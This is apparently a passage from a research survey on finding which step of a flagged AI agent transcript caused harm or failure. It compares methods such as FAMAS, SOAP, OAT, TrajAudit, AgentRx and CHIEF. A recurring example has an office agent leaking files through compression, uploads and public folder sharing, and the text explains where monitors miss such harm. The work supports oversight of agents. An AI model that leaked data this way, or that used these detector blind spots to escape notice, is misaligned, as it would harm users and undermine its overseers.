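A single missed flag is enough to clear a harmful kind of step. Spectrum-based fault localisation, a method for finding bugs in software, is more forgiving. Programmers run many tests, record which parts of the program each test uses, and rank the parts by how strongly they are associated with failure. The Ochiai formula, a common way of scoring them, also works for kinds of step:

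score = *f* / √(*F*(*f* + *s*))

Here *f* is the number of flagged transcripts that contain the kind, *s* is the number of unflagged ones that do, and *F* is the number of flagged transcripts in all. The six transcripts give these scores:

| Kind of step | Flagged runs with it | Unflagged runs with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress files | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Upload to an outside site | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
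| Share a folder publicly | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Edit a report | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Search folders | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Delete a draft | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Email a colleague | 1 | 2 | 0.29 |

Suppose the judge misses the harm in a seventh run, in which the agent only compresses and uploads files. Clearing would drop both compressing and uploading, but the formula lowers their scores only to 0.75, which is still the highest. The formula can't separate the two any better than clearing can, and it ranks compressing, which is harmless, above public sharing, which is certainly harmful.

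In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to failed runs of multi-agent systems. Their method, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times from the start. A language model then turns each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS scores each group with a formula related to Ochiai's that also accounts for how often an action is repeated and its share of the agent's activity. The method assumes that the decisive error will recur in other failed runs of the task and be less common in successful ones.

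FAMAS ranked the annotated error first in 54 of 184 failures from Who&When. With only five reruns per failure, it ranked the error first in 46 on average. A version with another standard formula, Tarantula, did so in only 4, mainly because Tarantula needs successful runs for comparison and some tasks had none. Without successful runs, even the Ochiai formula only measures how often a step recurs, so a routine planning step can score as high as the error.

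An overseer who can't rerun anything would need existing records of the same or similar tasks. How steps are sorted into kinds also matters. *TrajAudit* points out that FAMAS groups steps by their actions and ignores the agent's written reasoning, an important clue in coding runs.

SkillMorph, a later method by the same group, pools evidence from different tasks, which is closer to working from an overseer's archive. In *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) run each task three times and use the ranking to decide which of an agent's written instructions to revise. They warn against treating every action in a successful run as harmless, because agents often repair their own mistakes, and an error fixed in one run may ruin another. SkillMorph has a language model look at the few steps around each action in a successful run. If the action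 introduced an error, it counts as evidence of failure even though the run succeeded.

The same caution applies to harm, since a run may be unflagged only because nobody opened the folder that the agent shared. SkillMorph's results are also weak evidence of how well the ranking itself works. On one benchmark, the agent succeeded in 92 percent of trials with the revised instructions, compared with 75 percent before and 89 percent for the best rival method. Those figures measure the combined effect of locating faults and rewriting instructions, so they don't show whether the actions ranked as suspicious were actually at fault.

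### Learning a step scorer from flags

Clearing and ranking both require a person or a model to decide which steps count as the same kind. Multiple-instance learning instead trains a model to score individual steps, using only labels on whole groups. Researchers call a group a bag and its members instances, so here each transcript is a bag and each step an instance. *SafeMIL* (2025) explains that a bag's label follows the any-one rule.

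Training repeats three operations:

1. The model gives every step in a transcript a probability of being harmful.
2. A pooling function combines these into one probability for the transcript, for example by taking the highest.
3. The training program compares that probability with the flag and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

Training lowers the score of every step in an unflagged transcript but requires only one high score in a flagged one. The model also learns what harmful steps have in common, so it can score steps it hasn't seen before. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) splits training into stages, first training a classifier on the bags, then using it to relabel the instances in positive bags, and finally training an ordinary classifier on the relabelled instances. *PPGuide* (2026) uses multiple-instance learning to find the parts of a robot's run that are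 relevant to failure, then steers the robot away from similar behaviour.

The standard version assumes that instances are independent and unordered, which is not true of steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, faced this problem with written maths solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They used opening segments of each solution as instances, so the model always saw a line together with everything before it. But the longest segment is the whole solution, and a model can predict the label from it alone. When they pooled by taking the highest score, the model soon learned to do this and gave all the shorter segments a meaningless default score.

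Their remedy is a weighted average of the segments' probabilities, in which a segment with probability *p* is weighted in proportion to *e* to the power *p*/*α*. A small *α* brings the result close to the highest probability, and a large one brings it close to a plain average. For segments with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.87 when *α* is 0.2 and 0.52 when *α* is 1. Every segment keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect training.

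Jia and colleagues proved that the correct instance labels are the only best solution to the training problem when *α* is small enough. The proof requires that harmless instances must not appear only in positive bags. Compressing files breaks this condition in the six transcripts, so a learned scorer has the same difficulty there as clearing does.

Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. This score balances accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. In a separate experiment, they combined human labels into one label per solution, and their method performed almost as well as a model trained on a label for every step. They chose *α* for the main experiment using one of ProcessBench's four parts, so the method still depended on some step labels.

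They also note that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which breaks the any-one rule just as unnoticed harm in an unflagged transcript does. Training a model of this size is practical only for an overseer with a large archive of both flagged and unflagged runs.

Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-5.6 Luna read each labelled transcript and label its steps. This is quicker, but a scorer trained on such labels will learn the labelling model's mistakes.

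### SOAP: learning from failed runs alone

An overseer may have flagged transcripts but no trustworthy unflagged ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method called SOAP for the corresponding case in task failure. SOAP uses a set of failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. It assumes that most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so it treats a step that differs from the common patterns as suspicious.

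SOAP works as follows:

1. **Representation:** An open-weight language model reads the task and the transcript up to a given step. SOAP averages the model's internal activations over the words of that step, which turns the step into a long list of numbers.
2. **Reference:** SOAP collects these lists for all steps in the reference runs and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which they lie. It keeps a band of these directions, chosen from the 20 strongest.
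3. **Base score:** For each step in the run under investigation, SOAP measures how strongly its list points along the directions in the band. It squares and averages these values and divides one by the result, so steps that fit the common patterns poorly get high scores.
4. **Rescoring:** SOAP adds part of the scores of later steps to the earlier steps they depend on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention, the weights with which it draws on earlier text.

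Rescoring is necessary because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. In one run, an agent wrote code that crashed when it looped over an empty search result, and the next step was the error message. The error message had the highest base score, but rescoring moved the blame to the code.

Suppose three steps have base scores of 2, 1 and 3, and both later steps depend mainly on the first. The later scores average 2. If SOAP adds 0.6 times that average to the first step's score, that score becomes 3.2, which is higher than the third step's 3.

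Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on five sets of failed runs, where each run had one step annotated as the decisive error. The table shows how often SOAP's first choice was that step when it used Qwen3.5-9B to read the transcripts.

| Failed runs | Number of runs | Average steps | Base score only | With rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 126 | 9 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
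| Who&When, hand-built system | 58 | 52 | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 10 | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 21 | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 29 | 21.0% | 23.2% |

Rescoring made a clear difference only in the first set. An overseer who read three candidates instead of one would have found the decisive step in 75 percent of the short Who&When runs and 43 percent of the long ones.

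SOAP needs few reference runs. The researchers used 30 percent of each set as references, but accuracy on the short Who&When runs was still 43.4 percent with only 12 reference runs instead of about 38. On the long runs, accuracy was 33.3 percent with six reference runs.

However, SOAP does use some step labels. The researchers used labels for another 20 percent of each set, or about 25 of the short Who&When runs, to choose settings such as which layers of the model to read, which band of directions to use, and how strongly to rescore. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels found 43.9 percent of the errors in the short runs, almost as many as SOAP, but only 20.7 percent in the long ones.

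A control experiment suggests that these choices and the model's own representations account for much of SOAP's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the directions from the failed runs with random ones and chose the settings again, SOAP still found 33.3 percent of the errors in the short runs, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Using the directions from the failed runs instead of random ones added about 14 points.

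Failed runs were better references than successful ones in some tests. With 50 runs from a separate collection of tool-use tasks as references, accuracy on the short runs was 42.9 percent using failed references and 38.1 percent using successful ones. On the long runs, accuracy was 28.7 percent with either kind.

SOAP never compares flagged with unflagged transcripts, so it can find a harmful step only if it looks unusual. If an agent shares folders publicly in most of its flagged runs, public sharing becomes a common pattern and may get a low score. Clearing and ranking, by contrast, work best on harm that recurs.

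### Comparing a run with healthy ones

The opposite approach is to learn what normal runs look like and search a bad run for departures from them. *Error Trace Regression*, an ICML 2026 paper, gives each step an anomaly score based on a reference set of healthy runs. It then uses this score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run is bound to fail. The aim is to find the root cause, such as a planning error at step 3 that does no visible damage until fifty steps later.

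On tasks involving simulated households, research questions and online shopping, the method identified 81 percent of the root-cause steps, a sensitivity of 0.81. A baseline that used the probability the language model gave to each step reached 0.47, and judging by the final outcome reached 0.23. The median distance from the true step also fell by 4.1 steps. Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so these figures don't show how many harmless steps an overseer would have to check. The paper proves that its estimates approach the true values as the data grows, but that proof doesn't show how many healthy runs are enough.

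Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, give a better idea of the number. They trained their method, OAT, on 103 successful runs, setting aside about a fifth of them to choose a threshold. OAT models how a language model's representation changes from step to step in successful runs, then marks the steps in a failed run whose representations are far from its prediction. In 88 failed runs from the same collection of tasks, 44 percent of the steps it marked had contributed to the failure, and it marked 48 percent of all the steps that had contributed.

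The threshold mistakenly marks about one in five ordinary steps. In the 200-step office run, it would produce about 40 false alarms, assuming the run resembled the references. A stricter threshold would leave fewer steps to check but miss more errors.

Reference runs used to search for harm have to be free of harm themselves, and success at the task doesn't guarantee that. If the office agent often finishes its reports by sending whole folders to the accountant, a model trained on those successful runs will treat the email at step 137 as normal.

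## Results of search methods on recorded agent runs

The simplest alternative to searching is to show a judge the whole transcript and ask which step was responsible. Since 2025, several teams have compared this with halving and with more elaborate searches. They all used runs where the agent failed at its task, so their results are only indirect evidence about finding harmful steps.

### Who&When

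*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset behind many of the scores in earlier sections. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on a task, such as answering a question that takes web searches and calculations. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their 126 runs have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have between 5 and 130 steps each.

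Each run has one error labeled as decisive. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to be correct. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest. Three experts read the logs to label the errors, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

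Taken literally, the definition always picks the agent's first mistake, as long as the task was still possible at that point, because all the later mistakes get corrected too. It does so even if the agent soon repaired the first mistake itself. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, so the labels depend partly on their judgment.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of finding the labelled step, with GPT-4o as the judge:

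- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the step.
- Halving: the judge reads the whole log and says which half contains the mistake. It then sees only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.

The table shows how often each method named the exact step when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task.

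| Method | 126 short runs | 58 long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | None |

On the short runs, all three methods did worse than guessing. On the long runs, each method gave between two and five correct answers, so their ranking means little. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, always naming the last step would have been right in about 12 percent of the long runs, more often than any of the three methods.

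Access to the task's correct answer raised the scores on the short runs to 24.0 percent for halving and 25.5 percent for reading step by step, but it did not improve the score for the direct question. An overseer looking for harm usually doesn't have a correct answer.

The direct question did best when an approximate answer was enough. On the long runs, it came within five steps of the label 43 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for halving and 34 percent for reading step by step. Zhang and colleagues also tried a combination in which the judge named the responsible agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps. This found the exact step in 12.3 percent of the long runs but used 149,177 tokens per run, almost nine times as many as the direct question.

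### Why this halving is not a group test

In a group test, the judge looks at a pool and says whether it contains anything harmful. In the Who&When version of halving, the judge looks at a stretch of the log and picks the half that seems more likely to contain the mistake. Both questions give the same information if there is exactly one mistake and the judge is always right, but they lead to very different searches when the judge errs.

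Suppose the mistake is at step 20 of a 64-step run, and the judge first picks steps 33 to 64. It must then keep choosing between halves that don't contain the mistake until it names one of those 32 steps. Because it can't answer "neither half", nothing reveals that the search has gone wrong. If the judge instead gave a yes-or-no verdict on each half, it could answer no to both, and the overseer could then return to steps 1 to 32. A search that updates probabilities does this automatically.

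The judge also loses context as the search goes on, as it would in an excerpt test without a header. It cannot answer "both halves", so the method finds only one step even if an agent leaked three files.

In this version of halving, the judge reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about twice the log. Consistent with this, halving used 2.03 times as many tokens as the direct question. Halving with yes-or-no verdicts needs only about one full pass.

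The low scores for halving therefore don't show that a search with yes-or-no verdicts would do equally badly. No published comparison of these methods on Who&When includes such a search.

### The same three methods on coding runs

*TrajAudit* repeats the comparison with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 102 failed coding runs. These runs average 52 steps of about 5,600 characters each. The team started with 500 runs and kept only those with a clear task and exactly one failing test, so that each failure would have a single origin. Runs with several independent errors would probably be harder.

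Without a reference solution, the direct question found the labelled step in 24.5 percent of the runs, reading step by step in 22.6 percent, and halving in 11.8 percent. When answers within three steps counted, halving reached 39 percent and the direct question 52 percent. Halving used 169,000 tokens per run, compared with 306,000 for reading step by step. A better judge improved the results of the direct question, but this form of halving still performed poorly.

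The team's own method found the step in 52.0 percent of the runs with 138,000 tokens each. It works in three stages:

1. A model reads the failed test and its error message, and says which phase of the work probably went wrong.
2. A program hides every tool result that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception".
3. A model reads the shortened transcript and reopens hidden results when it needs them.

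This is a search, because what the model reads next depends on what it has found. But it never tests a pool, and much of its success depends on the clue from the failed test. Accuracy fell to 34.3 percent without the first stage and to 38.2 percent without the second. In the office example, a call from the accountant might provide a similar clue, but a flag alone would not.

The labels have better support than those in Who&When. Annotators corrected the labelled step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. There was no control that kept the original action, but chance successes at the 28 percent rate Canale and Soulis measured can't explain 30 out of 30. However, correcting a different step might also have worked.

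### Checking steps against expectations

A judge may find errors more easily if it has something specific to check. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have a model write constraints from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the transcript so far. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's output and found a different number. A judge then reads the transcript with a list of all the violations and names the critical step.

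Barke and colleagues first released their collection with 115 failed runs, and the current version has 170. With GPT-5 as the judge, the results were as follows:

| Source of the runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
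| Mixed earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The AgentRx paper's headline gain of 75 percent is over a modified Who&When method. The gain over asking the same judge directly is between 2 and 13 percentage points. This range slightly overstates the improvement because the table uses the best version of AgentRx for each source. The best version for the cloud incidents used a checklist of error types and no constraint violations. One version of AgentRx costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

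CHIEF, a method by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, is closer to group testing. It divides the log into subtasks and has a model write down what a good result for each would look like. The search then narrows in three stages:

1. Working back from the end, the model compares each subtask's result with the expected one. Subtasks that fall short become suspects.
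2. Within each suspect subtask, the model checks each agent's work.
3. Within the work of each suspect agent, it checks the individual steps.

CHIEF's search resembles Dorfman's procedure, with subtasks as the pools, because the model looks inside a subtask only after a positive verdict. Several subtasks can be positive, whereas only one half can be in Who&When. Finally, CHIEF discards errors that came from an earlier step or that the agents later corrected.

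Adding the three-stage search to CHIEF's map of the log raised accuracy from 24.6 to 34.1 percent on the short Who&When runs and from 19.0 to 22.4 percent on the long ones, where the gain was only two runs. Adding the final filter raised accuracy to 52.0 percent on the short runs and 29.3 percent on the long ones. The model had the correct answer to the task in these tests.

FALAT, the method by Rafi and colleagues, also narrows its search from large stretches to single steps. It first writes down expectations for the task without reading the intermediate steps. It then summarises the transcript in separate windows, collects suspicious steps, and drops those whose effects never reached the final answer. The model checks up to three remaining candidates, chooses one, and compares it with the neighbouring steps in case it settled too early on a plausible step. This last check can correct a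 choice that is slightly off, but not one that is far from the right step.

### Selecting steps for a judge that reads everything

A search might also help by pointing a judge to the right part of the transcript without hiding the rest. *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this on the long Who&When runs. One model selected a small set of steps, and a judge then read the full log together with the selection.

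When a model selected the steps without special guidance, it included the labelled step more often than random selection did, but the judge's final answers didn't improve. A selector that looked for possible sources of the error improved them only modestly, and the whole procedure used more than four times as many tokens as asking the question directly. Selecting the right step is therefore not enough if the judge still can't tell which of the selected steps it is.

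### High scores on planted errors

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses a simple statistical model instead of a judge. The model is trained on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their words and fragments of words. It ranked the right step first in 90.9 percent of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, a later collection with planted errors, and in 27.1 percent of 218 naturally occurring failures from TraceElephant.

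Planting an error can leave traces that make it easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier that processes each step alone, so it can't compare a claim with an earlier result. It found 95 and 100 percent of the planted errors from the reasoning text in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of those systems, the last step with recorded reasoning is the planted error 99.7 percent of the time.

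Judges can learn such shortcuts. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on labels from that system, and both scored nearly 100 percent. After the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the steps following the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

RecordRoute is similarly weak on agent systems it wasn't trained on. Duan and colleagues trained it on seven systems and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each system had been the test system. Over all the runs, it found 49.0 percent of the errors, while a baseline that always picks the last step found 49.4 percent.

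Labels on natural failures can also favour a simple rule. In three sets of customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines*, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, because most labels mark the point where the agent gave up. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the same rule did little better than chance.

### Comparing the scores

The next table compares each method with asking a judge directly. The Who&When rows use the strongest direct result that Rafi and colleagues quote, which came from Claude Sonnet 4. The AgentRx figures are averages over all 170 runs.

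| Method | Date | Failed runs | Direct question | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 2026 | 102 coding runs | 25% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 12% (same model) |
| TrajAudit | 2026 | 102 coding runs | 25% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52% (same model) |
| AgentRx | 2026 | 170 mixed runs | 49% (GPT-5) | 56% (same model) |
| CHIEF, own report | February 2026 | Who&When, short | 39% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 46% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
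| CHIEF, own report | February 2026 | Who&When, long | 19% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 29% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| CHIEF, rerun by Rafi and colleagues | June 2026 | Who&When, short | 39% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 30% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| CHIEF, rerun by Rafi and colleagues | June 2026 | Who&When, long | 19% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| FALAT | June 2026 | Who&When, short | 39% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 46% (MiniMax 2.5) |
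| FALAT | June 2026 | Who&When, long | 19% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 29% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| RecordRoute | November 2026 | Who&When, short | 39% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 37% (trained ranker) |
| RecordRoute | November 2026 | 218 TraceElephant runs | 24% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 27% (trained ranker) |

Only the first three rows compare a method with asking the same model directly. In the other rows, a difference may come from the model rather than the method. For example, when asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 found almost three times as many errors in the short Who&When runs as GPT-4o did.

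On the long runs, CHIEF found 17 of 58 errors in its original paper and 6 when Rafi and colleagues tested it with a model of the same name. Different settings, such as how much the model may think before answering, could explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the lower figures are a reason not to rely on the higher ones.

Who&When and TrajAudit mark the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, while AgentRx marks the first failure from which the agent never recovers. The 44 Magentic-One runs in AgentRx come from Who&When, but some have new labels. In one, the agents recovered from the error marked in Who&When by opening a file instead of a web page. They later failed because of a made-up file path, which is the step marked in AgentRx. A method that names the earlier step is therefore correct only under the Who&When label.

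FAMAS, which reruns each task and compares failed runs with successful ones, has the highest score on the long Who&When runs. According to Wang and colleagues, it found 41.4 percent of the errors but used about 432,000 tokens per run, eight times as many as CHIEF.

### The missing experiment on harm

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to apply pooled designs to transcripts flagged for harm. VERSE replays selected steps, and the study of prefix values bisects a run by resuming the agent partway through, but both concern task failure. *OS-Sentinel* comes closest, because its prompts have a safety judge assess five consecutive steps at a time. Those verdicts could serve as the first round of Dorfman's procedure, with single-step tests as the second.

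An experiment to fill this gap could use the transcripts that Wang and colleagues built for HINTBench, which have a risk label for the whole run and labels for each risky step. The researchers would proceed as follows:

1. **Define a harmful step.** The labelling instructions that Gu and colleagues use distinguish the first sign of what is coming, the first unsafe action and the first action that makes the harm real. In the office run, step 52 might be the first sign, while step 137 is both of the others. The researchers would have to choose one meaning and mark every step that fits it, since the first such step is not enough.
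2. **Measure the judge.** They would count its misses and false alarms at several pool sizes. Pools from safe transcripts would show how often the judge objects to an excerpt just because context is missing.
3. **Run the searches.** The same judge would answer the direct question, test every step singly, and give verdicts for repeated halving, halving with probabilities and a fixed set of pools.
4. **Match the cost.** The judge would also answer the direct question several times, until it had used as many tokens as the search. Without this comparison, a pooled search might do better only because it used the judge more.
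5. **Count both kinds of mistake.** The results would give the share of harmful steps found and the number of harmless steps named, along with verdicts and tokens.

HINTBench's transcripts average 24 steps, which is too short to show a large reduction in the number of tests. With two harmful steps, repeated halving would need up to 12 verdicts after the flag, compared with 24 single tests. In a 200-step transcript, it would need at most 18, compared with 200. The experiment therefore also needs longer transcripts, and enough of them to estimate success rates precisely. The standard error of a success rate can be as high as 6.6 percentage points with 58 transcripts, as in the long part of Who&When, but is at most 2.5 points with 400.

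Because most of HINTBench's errors are planted, the researchers should also run a classifier that sees one step at a time, as Xu and Gao did. If it finds most of the harmful steps, the transcripts are a poor test of any search. A separate set of transcripts should contain harm that needs two steps together, such as saving a password and later posting it. The researchers could use that set to compare excerpt tests with replays in a safe copy of the environment, and count how often each search marks a step as harmless when the harm depended on it.
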